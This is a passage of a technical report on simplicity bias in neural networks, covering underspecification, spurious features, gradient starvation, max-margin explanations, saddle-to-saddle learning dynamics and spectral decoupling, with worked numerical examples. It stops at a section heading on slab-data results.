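# Simplicity bias in trained networks and ensembles

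## What does it mean for a model to choose among several explanations?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on features of their input that are easy to learn, even when harder features predict the right answer as well or better. It matters when more than one rule fits the training data. In the running example of Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A network could classify these photographs by the shape of the animal or by the ground, and either rule would label all of them correctly. The two rules give different labels only for photographs that break the pattern, such as one of a cow on a beach.

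Each rule explains the labels because it maps every training image to its label. The network "chooses" a rule, without deliberating, in the sense that training ends at that rule and not at another that would have fitted equally well.

### What the loss permits

A classifier gives each photograph a raw score, called the logit, and then converts it into a probability. Here a positive logit means "cow" and a negative one means "camel", and the correct label y is +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The loss measures how badly a logit s fits the label. A common version is ln(1 + exp(−y·s)), which is close to zero when the logit is far from zero with the right sign, and grows as the logit moves the wrong way. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means training a model to minimise its average loss on the training examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly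 calculates and makes small changes to them that would lower the average loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step.

A feature is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. Here there are two. Let a be +1 for a cow-shaped animal and −1 for a camel-shaped one, and let b be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Now consider the classifiers with logit

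s = 3·(w·a + (1 − w)·b), with w anywhere from 0 to 1.

Setting w = 1 gives a pure shape classifier, w = 0 gives a pure background classifier, and values in between give a mixture. In every training photograph a and b both equal y, so whatever the value of w, the logit is 3y and the loss is ln(1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.049. ERM therefore gives no reason to prefer one value of w to another. For the cow on the beach, a is +1 and b is −1. The shape classifier still outputs +3, an even mixture outputs 0, and the background classifier outputs −3, which gives it a loss of about 3.05.

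This condition, in which several predictors fit the training data but disagree on other inputs, is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to the whole training pipeline, which is underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. Testing on held-out data is the standard safeguard against a bad model, but it does not help here. If the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, their cows also stand on grass, and both classifiers pass.

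The difference appears only under distribution shift, when a model is used on data that differ from its training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as a consequence of how empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is defined. ERM estimates risk from data like the training data, so it leaves performance on other data unspecified. Such shifts are common. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) collected animal images from twenty fixed camera traps, each with a nearly constant background, and found that classifiers generalised poorly to camera locations absent from training.

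A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the model. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the intended use and can't be determined from the photographs alone. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) observe in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that pictures of birds against blue sky could equally support a task in which the labels refer to the background. Similarly, someone building a terrain classifier from the cow and camel pictures would regard the animals as the spurious feature. In medicine the intended use is usually clearer. Lee and colleagues cite a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place to treat it. A classifier that detects the drain does well on such images but worse on untreated patients, the ones it is meant to find.

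Real datasets are rarely as ambiguous as the cows and camels example. The predictiveness of a feature is how accurately that feature, used alone, determines the label in the training data. Shape and ground both have a predictiveness of 100% in the example. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark of bird cut-outs pasted onto landscapes, in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land in training. A classifier that used only the background would get one training image in twenty wrong, so the loss favours using the bird, but only because of those images.

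In other cases, a model can reach the lowest loss only by using the spurious feature. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information missing from the image, in which case the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the ink. Such a failure can be explained without simplicity bias, which is meant to explain why networks neglect a feature that would have worked as well or better.

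### What training selects

When many predictors achieve equally low loss, something other than the loss value determines which one training returns. This is inductive bias, the mostly implicit assumptions that lead a learning procedure to one solution among those that fit. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trace it to four sources: the architecture, the training data, the form of the loss function and the optimisation method.

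Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this choice among explanations with a small experiment on images of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape or location would solve the task, as would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A standard fully connected network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to random guessing once the objects moved. They add that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so its architecture would have ruled out the location rule even with the same training images.

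More recent work shows that subtler design choices can also change the outcome. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports experiments on collages that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph, where either part is enough to determine the label. Changing the activation function, the simple nonlinear function inside each unit of the network, shifted learning towards one part or the other but did not completely eliminate shortcuts.

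How easy a feature is for a given set-up to learn is separate from how well it predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "availability" for how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. Papers in this field often call a highly available feature "salient". In the cow photographs, the ground fills much of the frame with a uniform colour. The outline of a distant, half-hidden animal is harder to extract and therefore much less available, even though it may predict the label perfectly.

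A preference for easy features can help or harm a network, depending on which feature is easy. Many researchers regard a bias towards simple functions as a leading reason why networks generalise at all, even though they have the capacity to memorise their training sets. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) surveys a large body of this work. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows both effects using digit images with an added spurious pixel. It compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features at a more even pace. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because its preference for the dominant feature favoured the digit. As the pixel grew brighter, Muon overtook SGD.

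### Finding out which feature a model uses

Ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish the shape classifier from the background classifier. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses randomised accuracy, which is the accuracy after one feature has been shuffled across examples. To shuffle the backgrounds, an experimenter gives each animal the background of a randomly drawn photograph without changing the animal. Half the cows then stand on sand, and the background carries no information about the label. A large fall in accuracy means that the model depended on the background.

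The table applies this to three members of the family above (w = 1, w = 0 and w = ½), assuming equal numbers of cows and camels and a coin toss whenever the logit is zero.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shape shuffled | Background shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape only | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Background only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Both, weighted equally | 100% | 75% | 75% |

However, accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose the model uses both features but gives shape twice the weight of the background, so that its logit is 2a + b. The sign always follows the shape, so the model scores 100%, 50% and 100%, the same as the shape-only classifier in the first row. But shuffling the background shrinks some of its logits from 3 to 1, which shows that the model uses the background too. Shah and colleagues therefore also compare logits, and they describe a model as invariant to a feature only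 if shuffling that feature leaves the logits essentially unchanged.

Models trained on real photographs usually rely partly on the object and partly on the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Models trained on the backgrounds alone reached roughly 40–50% accuracy, against 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds were informative. Models trained on whole images were less accurate when objects were pasted over backgrounds from a random class than when the backgrounds came from the right class. The gap was 13 to 22 percentage points for models trained on the nine-class set and 6 to 14 points for models trained on the full ImageNet. These losses are substantial, but all the models stayed far above chance, so none of the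 results resembles the background-only row of the table. The more accurate models tended to depend on backgrounds less.

Shuffling also measures only what the predictions depend on. A network might compute the animal's shape in its layers without using it in the output. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports signs of something like this on the same kind of two-part image that Shah and colleagues used.

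### Ensembles and the two claims

One network may learn the wrong explanation, so an obvious remedy is to train several. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) popularised the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* and recommended five networks by default. They trained each network on the full dataset and found that random starting weights and a random order of examples supplied enough variety. Giving each network its own resampled dataset made results worse.

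Underspecification is the reason to hope that such an ensemble will hold several explanations. If many settings of the weights fit the data, independent runs ought to land on different ones. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that averaging over models should help most in this situation, and *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) describes the different settings as "a diverse variety of compelling explanations for the data". Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) give evidence for this in *Deep Ensembles*. They measured how often networks disagreed on standard image datasets, and found that networks from different random starts differed far more in their predictions than successive snapshots of a single run did.

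An ensemble would benefit considerably if its networks used different features. Suppose three of five networks used shape and two used the ground. For the cow on the beach, with logits of +3 and −3 as before, their average probability for "cow" would be about 0.59, a useful signal that something was odd. Five networks that all used the ground would average about 0.05 and be confidently wrong. Yet those five could still disagree on plenty of photographs, for example over where dry grass ends and sand begins. Fort and colleagues measured disagreement between predictions, which does not establish that the networks rely on different features.

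Two claims therefore need testing. The first is that a single network trained by ERM settles on the easiest feature and neglects the others. The proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, in which a quickly learned feature removes the error signal needed to learn other features. The second is that an ensemble of such networks does the same, because every member has the same bias. Lee and colleagues assert both claims in their paper's introduction, citing Shah and colleagues among others for the first.

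Researchers differ in how strongly they state the bias. Lee and colleagues write that ERM "tends to" select the most salient features. Shah and colleagues report exclusive reliance on the simplest feature, but on datasets they designed for the purpose, and they conjecture that the result extends to other data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, still call the bias well documented but make it conditional on the amount of data. Their theory predicts that, with enough data, a learner moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature because the improvement in fit outweighs the extra complexity. On that account, more photographs of cows on grass would never make the learner abandon the background classifier, since its fit is already perfect, but more Waterbirds images might.

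The second claim faces a more direct challenge. Teney and colleagues hold that changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, has no effect on the simplicity bias. D'Amour and colleagues found that pipelines that differ only in their seed can produce predictors that encode different shortcuts. Both could be right if one feature is far more available than the others in the first group's data, while several are about equally available in the second's.

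## Why does gradient descent learn the easiest feature and then neglect the others?

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss, so the weights attached to the most available feature grow first. Once that feature fits the training examples, the loss is close to zero, and so is the error signal used to update every weight. The weights attached to slower features then almost stop growing while they are still small.

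### A worked example with two features

The arithmetic in this example is original to this report. Each input consists of two numbers, (3y, y), where the label y is +1 or −1. Either number alone determines the label, so the two features are equally predictive, but the first is three times as large and therefore more available. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂, both starting at zero, outputs the logit 3y·w₁ + y·w₂. The margin is the logit multiplied by the label, which measures how strongly the model favours the correct label. Every input here has the same margin, m = 3w₁ + w₂, and the loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)).

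Differentiating the loss shows that a small step of gradient descent raises w₁ by an amount proportional to 3r and w₂ by an amount proportional to r, where

r = 1 / (1 + exp(m)).

The error signal r is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so it starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model grows confident in the correct label. Both weights depend on this same error signal.

Because w₁ always grows three times as fast as w₂, w₁ = 3w₂ throughout training, and the margin is 10w₂. When the margin reaches 4.6, the loss is about 0.01 and the weights are (1.38, 0.46). The strong feature then contributes 4.14 of the margin and the weak one 0.46, a ratio of nine to one. The ratio is this large because the strong feature's size both speeds up the growth of its weight and multiplies that weight's effect on the logit. By this point the error signal has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so both weights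 grow fifty times more slowly than at the start.

If the weak feature had been the only one, it would have needed a weight of 4.6 to reach the same loss, but its weight is only a tenth of that. Removing the strong feature from an input leaves a logit of 0.46, and the model's confidence in the right label falls from 99% to about 61%. If the strong feature is present but points to the wrong label, as the sand does for the cow on the beach, the model gives the right label a probability of about 2.5%.

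Some of this weakness arises because a small feature takes longer to learn even on its own. The rest comes from competition with the strong feature, as a comparison at equal training time shows, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With both features present, the margin reaches 4.6 at time 10.3, and the weak feature has a weight of 0.46. A model trained on the weak feature alone for the same time gives it a weight of 2.21, nearly five times as large. Longer training closes this gap in principle, because the logistic loss never quite reaches zero, but it would take impractically long. The weak feature reaches a weight of 4.6 at time 103 when trained alone. Alongside the strong feature, it reaches that weight when the total margin is 46, at a time of roughly 10¹⁹.

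### What a second layer changes

In the linear model the ratio between the weights stays at three to one. A network with more layers makes the outcome much more lopsided. Suppose each weight is a product of two factors, w = u·v, as if the signal passed through two layers in a row. The update to u is proportional to v, and the update to v is proportional to u, so a weight that is already large grows faster. While u and v are equal, each weight grows like money at compound interest, and the strong feature earns three times the rate. If both weights start at w₀, then at every later moment

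w₁/w₀ = (w₂/w₀)³.

If all the factors start at 0.1, then w₀ = 0.01. By the time the strong feature's contribution 3w₁ reaches 4.6, w₁ has grown 153-fold and w₂ only about fivefold, so their ratio is 29 to 1. If the factors start at 0.01 instead, w₁ has to grow about 15,000-fold to make the same contribution, and the ratio is 617 to 1. Removing the strong feature now leaves a confidence of 51% in the first case and 50.1% in the second, both close to chance. A smaller start gives a larger ratio because the weights compound at different rates for longer before the error signal fades.

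Repeating the calculation with three factors per weight separates the effect of depth from that of starting size. The table gives the ratio w₁ : w₂ when the strong feature contributes 4.6, for equal starting values of the whole weight.

| Factors per weight | Weights start at 0.01 | Weights start at 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Two | 29 to 1 | 617 to 1 |
| Three | 59 to 1 | about 4,800 to 1 |

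If each weight is the product of two factors and starts at 0.01, the weak weight reaches 1 only when the strong weight reaches 10,000. The margin would then be about 30,000, and the error signal would be far too small for a computer to represent in ordinary arithmetic. In practice, the network never learns the weak feature.

Depth doesn't strengthen every part of the advantage, however. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, derive how fast the logit grows in a network with N layers under strong simplifying assumptions. In the notation used here, a feature of size k that contributes c to the logit grows at the rate

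N · k^(2/N) · c^(2 − 2/N) · r.

As N rises, the power 2/N falls towards zero, so the size of the feature matters less directly. The power on c rises towards 2, so the feature that is already ahead gains more. In a very deep network of this type, a small head start can therefore matter more than the size of the feature. The larger feature in the table stays ahead partly because equal starting weights give it a larger starting contribution.

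### Exact solutions for deep linear networks

The compound growth in this example is a special case of an older result. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which stack several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but its training is nonlinear because its output depends on the product of the layers' weights. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its strength k measures how strongly the two are correlated.

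For a network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error, they found how long a mode takes to grow from a small value w₀ to a value w:

t = (1/2k) · ln[ w(k − w₀) / (w₀(k − w)) ],

with time in units set by the learning rate. The mode ends at w = k. Apart from a slowly varying logarithm, the learning time is inversely proportional to the strength, so a mode three times as strong takes about a third of the time. The growth curve is S-shaped, with a long flat stretch followed by a quick rise. Putting numbers into the formula shows what a small start does. Take modes of strength 3 and 1. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached 6% of its final value if both started at 0.01, and 0.3% if both started at 0.0001.

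The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights aligned with the modes. Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulations of linear networks started from small random weights, and with a nonlinear network on the same task. The solution matched both reasonably well, though they caution that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

This theory explains why the network learns the easiest feature first, but not why it then neglects the others. In the exact solution, each mode has its own error, k − w, which no other mode can reduce, so the network learns the weak mode later but always learns it. In the worked example, the two features predict the same label and share one error, so the strong feature can remove that error and leave none for the weak feature to learn from. Gradual learning leads to lasting neglect only when features are redundant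 in this way.

### How gradient starvation got its name

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term gradient starvation for this loss of error signal. They considered a network with one hidden layer and data with two features. Both features appear only in class 1, so either one is enough to identify the class. Every example in the class has the first feature, but only a fraction λ has the second.

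They stop training once the network gives every example of class 1 a probability of at least 1 − δ, and then ask how confident it is about an input that has only the rarer feature. Their theorem caps that confidence at

1 / (1 + exp(−λ · ln((1 − δ)/δ))).

If one training example in ten has the second feature and the network predicts every training example with 99.99% confidence, its confidence on an input with only the second feature is at most 72%. If one in a hundred has it, the limit is 52%. The limits are low because, much as in the worked example, the network learns the rarer feature only from examples that also contain the common one, and the common feature has already removed most of the error on those examples.

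Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs, trained a standard deep network on them, and obtained 100% accuracy on test images altered in the same way. On unaltered test images, accuracy was 43.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Features such as ears and whiskers were still in the training photographs, but the network had evidently made little use of them. The researchers attribute this to frequency, because brightness marked every image while any particular detail of an animal appears in only some. But brightness is also much easier to extract than the shape of an ear, so the experiment can't separate the effects of frequency and availability. The theorem also relies on strong assumptions, including that a single straight boundary can separate the classes.

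### The formal account

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gives the most detailed theory of the effect. It studies very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime. As a network's width goes to infinity, training moves each weight so little that the logits become approximately linear in the weights. A matrix Φ, which stays fixed during training, then describes the whole network. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the logit of example i changes with weight j.

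A feature here is a direction in weight space. The directions come from multiplying each row of Φ by the label of its example and applying singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix into independent directions ordered by size. Each feature's singular value is its strength, written k here, and the decomposition also gives the amount of that feature in every example. The network's response to feature j, written zⱼ, is the sum of the margins of all the examples, each weighted by the amount of feature j in that example.

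Starvation then has an exact definition. Let zⱼ* be the response to feature j at the end of training, when the loss is at its minimum. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(kᵢ²) < 0,

that is, if making feature i stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature j, with feature j itself unchanged.

Their Theorem 2 states that this happens under the following conditions:

- The network is in the linear regime just described, and the task has two classes.
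- The loss is the logistic loss plus weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which gives training a definite end point.
- There are two features of unequal strength, with k₁ larger than k₂.
- The features are weakly coupled. Each belongs mainly to its own examples or block of examples, but a small amount δ of each also appears in the other's.

Learning one feature reduces the error left for another only when the two are coupled. If they never appeared in the same examples, each would have a separate error to reduce, as in Saxe and colleagues' solution. With coupling, strengthening the first feature also raises the margins of examples that mainly contain the second. This leaves less error in those examples, and the errors that remain at the end of training determine how large the response to each feature is.

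Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two training examples, holding k₂ at 2 while k₁ rises from 2 to 6. In their plots, the first response grows and the second shrinks. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, the first response rises from 3.7 to 6.2 and the second falls from 0.53 to 0.36 (again the report author's own calculation). The response to the weaker feature drops by about a third, even though that feature has not changed.

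Features in this sense need not match what a person would call a feature. Every input in the worked example is a multiple of (3, 1), so the decomposition finds only one feature, in that direction, and there is no second feature to starve. Any perfectly redundant features merge into one in the same way. The theorem covers the more common case where two properties overlap in many examples but vary separately in some.

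### The two moons

Pezeshki and colleagues showed this effect in a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. They trained it on points in a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents known as the two moons. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape and used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the crescents along the horizontal axis. After training on the shifted points, the network separated the classes by the horizontal coordinate almost alone, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points.

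The shift made the horizontal coordinate sufficient without taking anything away from the vertical one. Longer training did not bring back the curve, nor did weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training), a different architecture or switching the optimiser to Adam. The result held on average over ten runs with new points and starting weights.

### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues derive a remedy from the same equations. Ordinary weight decay charges the same price for moving the weights in any direction. A strong feature needs only a small movement to produce a large logit, so it reaches a given margin cheaply. Spectral decoupling drops the penalty on weights and penalises the logits themselves:

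loss = Σ ln(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) · Σ (logit of example i)².

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A logit now incurs the same penalty whichever feature produced it, so the strong feature loses its advantage. In the equations, the penalty exactly cancels the strengths of the features, so the error on each example evolves independently of the others. The paper's intuition is that, partway through training, the network can lower its loss on an example either by growing more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning another one. Growing more confident also inflates the logits of examples that the first feature already fits, which the penalty discourages.

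In the linear worked example, spectral decoupling reduces the model's reliance on the strong feature only if that feature points to the wrong label for some inputs. Since the square of a logit equals the square of the margin, each example contributes ln(1 + exp(−m)) + (λ/2)m², which is smallest where r = λm. With λ = 0.01, this happens at a margin of about 3.4. If every input is (3y, y), the penalty acts on both weights in the same three-to-one proportion as the loss does. Training stops early, at weights of about (1.01, 0.34), and the model relies on the strong feature as much as before. If one input in ten is instead (−3y, y), the strong feature points to the wrong label for those inputs. The penalised loss is still lowest when every margin is 3.4, but this now requires 3w₁ + w₂ = −3w₁ + w₂, so the strong feature's weight must be zero.

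The datasets used to test the method do contain such examples. With spectral decoupling, the network learned the curved boundary between the two moons. In Coloured MNIST, the model must distinguish handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of test images. A network trained by ERM scored 23.7% on the test images, while one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images.

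The improved network still used colour. Both networks gave the wrong answer about 90% of the time when shown images with colour and no digit, but only the ERM network gave its answers with certainty. The improved network's lower confidence in colour let the digit's shape prevail when both were present. However, this test is not a clean case of simplicity bias, because minimising the training loss is enough to favour colour. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them, and colour predicts more than that in training. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose every method's settings using performance on the test images, and they present the result only as a sign that the penalty can control which features a network learns.

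CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, is a more realistic test. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, rose from 40.4% under ERM to 83.2% with spectral decoupling, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. For this task the researchers used a variant that pulls the logits towards a chosen value rather than zero, and they tuned its four settings for worst-group performance.

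That comparison overstates the method's advantage. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated it after also tuning the ERM baseline's learning rate and weight decay. This raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 72.8% and reduced the method's gain from 43 percentage points to 9. They also ran the comparison on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of certain identities are correlated with the label "toxic". The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. In the last two columns, the researchers selected models without knowing which subgroup each image or comment belonged to.

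| Dataset | ERM, groups known | Spectral decoupling, groups known | ERM, groups unknown | Spectral decoupling, groups unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

The gains of 7 to 13 points are more persuasive than the original result because they appear on all three datasets and persist without subgroup labels. However, there were only two runs, and ERM's score on CelebA had a standard deviation of more than 9 points across them.

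### Does starvation explain the neglect?

Puli and colleagues agree that penalising logits works but disagree about why. They argue that accounts of early training, including Shah and colleagues' theorem that a network learns a linear feature before a nonlinear one, do not explain why the network doesn't learn the better feature later. They instead point to the solution that training approaches. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns its weights towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A large feature needs only a small weight to reach that margin.

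One experiment demonstrates this with inputs of 300 numbers. One number always matches the label, a second is ten times as large and matches the label 90% of the time, and the rest are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but scored under 40% on a test set where the large feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The model had used the large feature for most training examples and memorised the exceptions using the noise. This took smaller weights overall than using the feature that was always correct. The training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the failure was not caused by stopping training too soon.

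In this task the weak-coupling assumption behind Theorem 2 fails but spectral decoupling still works, so Puli and colleagues conclude that the starvation theory cannot explain the method's success there. They argue that the penalty pushes all margins towards the same value, and that only the perfect feature can give every example an equal margin. Three other losses they designed to encourage equal margins also helped on all three real datasets.

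The starvation and max-margin accounts overlap. The equations of Pezeshki and colleagues also lead to equal margins whenever the network can set each example's logit separately. In the one-layer worked example, the max-margin solution is (0.3, 0.1), the same three-to-one ratio that gradient descent produces from its first step. Starvation explains why the weak feature's weight stops growing, while the max-margin argument describes the solution the weights approach if training continues. If a feature has not been learned so far and is not part of the max-margin solution, training longer will not add it.

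Theorem 2 is narrower than the name "gradient starvation" implies. It compares the end points of training for features of different strengths, but does not describe how the gradients change along the way. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points this out while using the theorem to interpret its experiments. In those experiments, networks trained on textures relied on a few coarse, low-frequency image components even though the many fine-grained components were more predictive. The networks could learn the fine components once the coarse ones no longer competed with them.

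The theorem's restriction to two weakly coupled features casts more doubt on how strong the effect is than on whether it occurs. Pezeshki and colleagues say that the reasoning extends pair by pair to any number of features, but they do not prove it, and a network with thousands of overlapping features could behave differently. Infinite width is a more serious restriction, because the features are then fixed from the start and training only changes how much the network uses each one. The compound growth that turned 3 to 1 into 617 to 1 can't occur, since it depends on weights changing by large multiples of their starting values. The theorem therefore leaves out the process by which depth and small starting weights sharpen the competition. The networks in the paper's experiments all had ordinary width and did change their features, so the experiments support the general idea more than they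 test the theorem.

### Learning in stages

Theory from 2025 and 2026 addresses this gap by studying networks whose features change during training. Much of it concerns saddles, which are points where the loss is flat in every direction to a first approximation but some direction still leads downhill. A network with all its weights at zero is at a saddle. Gradient descent from small initial weights stays near this saddle for a while, escapes along the direction in which the weights grow fastest, and then slows down near another saddle, where the network has learned something new. The loss therefore has long plateaus separated by sudden drops. Earlier work, such as *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023), had proved that certain two-layer networks learn the relevant inputs one after another in this way.

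Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this explanation to several types of network. They measure the simplicity of a solution by the number of units needed to express it, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. They argue that any resting point of a small network is also a resting point, usually a saddle, of any larger network of the same type. If two units in a large network have equal weights, they receive equal updates and stay equal, so the network continues to behave like a smaller one. They also argue that when the initial weights are small, training tends to add only one or a few effective units at a time.

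They quantify this last part for linear networks. If the starting weights have size ε, the weights along the second-strongest direction are still of order ε^(1 − k₂/k₁) when those along the strongest reach ordinary size. With strengths k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 1, the exponent is 2/3. Cutting the starting factors from 0.1 to 0.01 should then shrink the weak feature's factors by 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, when the strong feature reaches a given level. The two-layer example agrees, since its weak factors fall from 0.231 to 0.050. Equal strengths would give an exponent of zero and no separation.

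In networks where a unit's output depends on the square of its weights, including a simplified form of attention, the separation comes from the starting weights, because the unit that starts with the largest weights grows first. Those weights are random, so chance affects which unit learns, whereas in linear networks the data determine which direction comes first. Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and the paths between them exist for a broad class of networks, but they analyse how training moves along those paths only for these two simplified families, partly by heuristic argument. For networks with standard ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the evidence for the full sequence comes from simulations.

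*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes two-layer networks in similar terms. Inactive units first align with whatever would reduce the remaining error most, and then one of them becomes active and the loss drops. Its proof covers diagonal linear networks, which have the same form as the u·v example above, in the limit of vanishingly small starting weights. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that along the best route for the first escape from zero, one direction dominates in the later layers, and its dominance increases with depth. They suggest that the later stages follow the same pattern but have not proved it.

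These theories explain why networks learn easy features first more convincingly than they explain why some hard features are never learned. Remaining error drives each new stage of learning. If a simple solution misclassifies many examples, the network moves on to a more complex one. If the simple solution already fits every example, as grass does in the cow example, the error is gone before the next stage begins. The theories therefore predict lasting neglect only for redundant features, which matches the worked example. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) shows that long training can also erase a feature that a very wide two-layer network has already learned, and that larger starting weights in the second layer make this less likely.

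There is less evidence for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that grammatical patterns deprive meaning of the error signal needed to learn it, because the loss curves far more steeply in the directions that encode grammar. Its derivation assumes this difference in curvature, a quadratic loss, and weights that start equally far from their targets in all directions. The gradients for grammar are then larger almost by definition. With a quadratic loss, however, learning along one of these directions does not reduce the error in the others. The argument therefore supports the claim that grammar is learned first, but does not show that learning it removes the error signal for meaning.

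*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) comes closer to observing that second step, in a different kind of network. It tracks gradient sizes in models that combine images with a second, more dominant type of input and pass both through a network of linked items. In the standard design, the gradient reaching the image part quickly died away. Adding a direct route from the images to the output produced a burst of learning, but the dominant input soon reduced the shared error and the image gradient collapsed again. The image part kept learning only when each type of input had its own additional loss. The measurements come from one dataset, but they match the mechanism closely, because the image part kept learning when it had an error signal that the dominant input could not reduce.

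## How complete is the neglect in controlled experiments?

In the worked example with inputs (3y, y), the weaker feature still supplied a tenth of the margin. Shah and colleagues (2020) found more extreme neglect when they trained networks on datasets in which many features each predict the label perfectly. The networks used the simplest feature and showed no measurable response to the rest. One feature was numerically larger in the worked example, but all the features in these datasets have the same range and the same gap between the classes, and differ only in the shape of the boundary.

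### Simplicity as a number of linear pieces

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. Each feature is a single number between −1 and 1, so it can be pictured as points along a line, with one colour for each of the two classes.

- **Linear.** Negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and positive ones between 0.1 and 1. One cut at zero separates them.
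- **Noisy linear.** Most examples follow the linear pattern, but a fraction p fall at random between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever their class. One cut is still the best rule, and it is right for a fraction 1 − p/2 of examples. The paper's everyday analogy is telling white swans from bears by colour, which fails only for polar bears.
- **k-slab.** The classes alternate along the line in k separate stretches. In a 3-slab, negative examples lie between about −0.27 and 0.27, and positive ones lie on both sides, from about 0.47 out to 1. Separating them takes two pieces. A 5-slab takes four and a 7-slab six.

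A slab is symmetrical about zero, so the sign of its value carries no information about the label. A network has to learn where the stretches begin and end.

The main dataset has 50 features, one linear and 49 independent 5-slabs. The data are rotated so that no single input number corresponds to a feature. A network could reach 100% accuracy with any one feature, but combining all 50 would put the boundary much further from the data and make the predictions harder to change with small modifications to the input.

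### Results on the slab data

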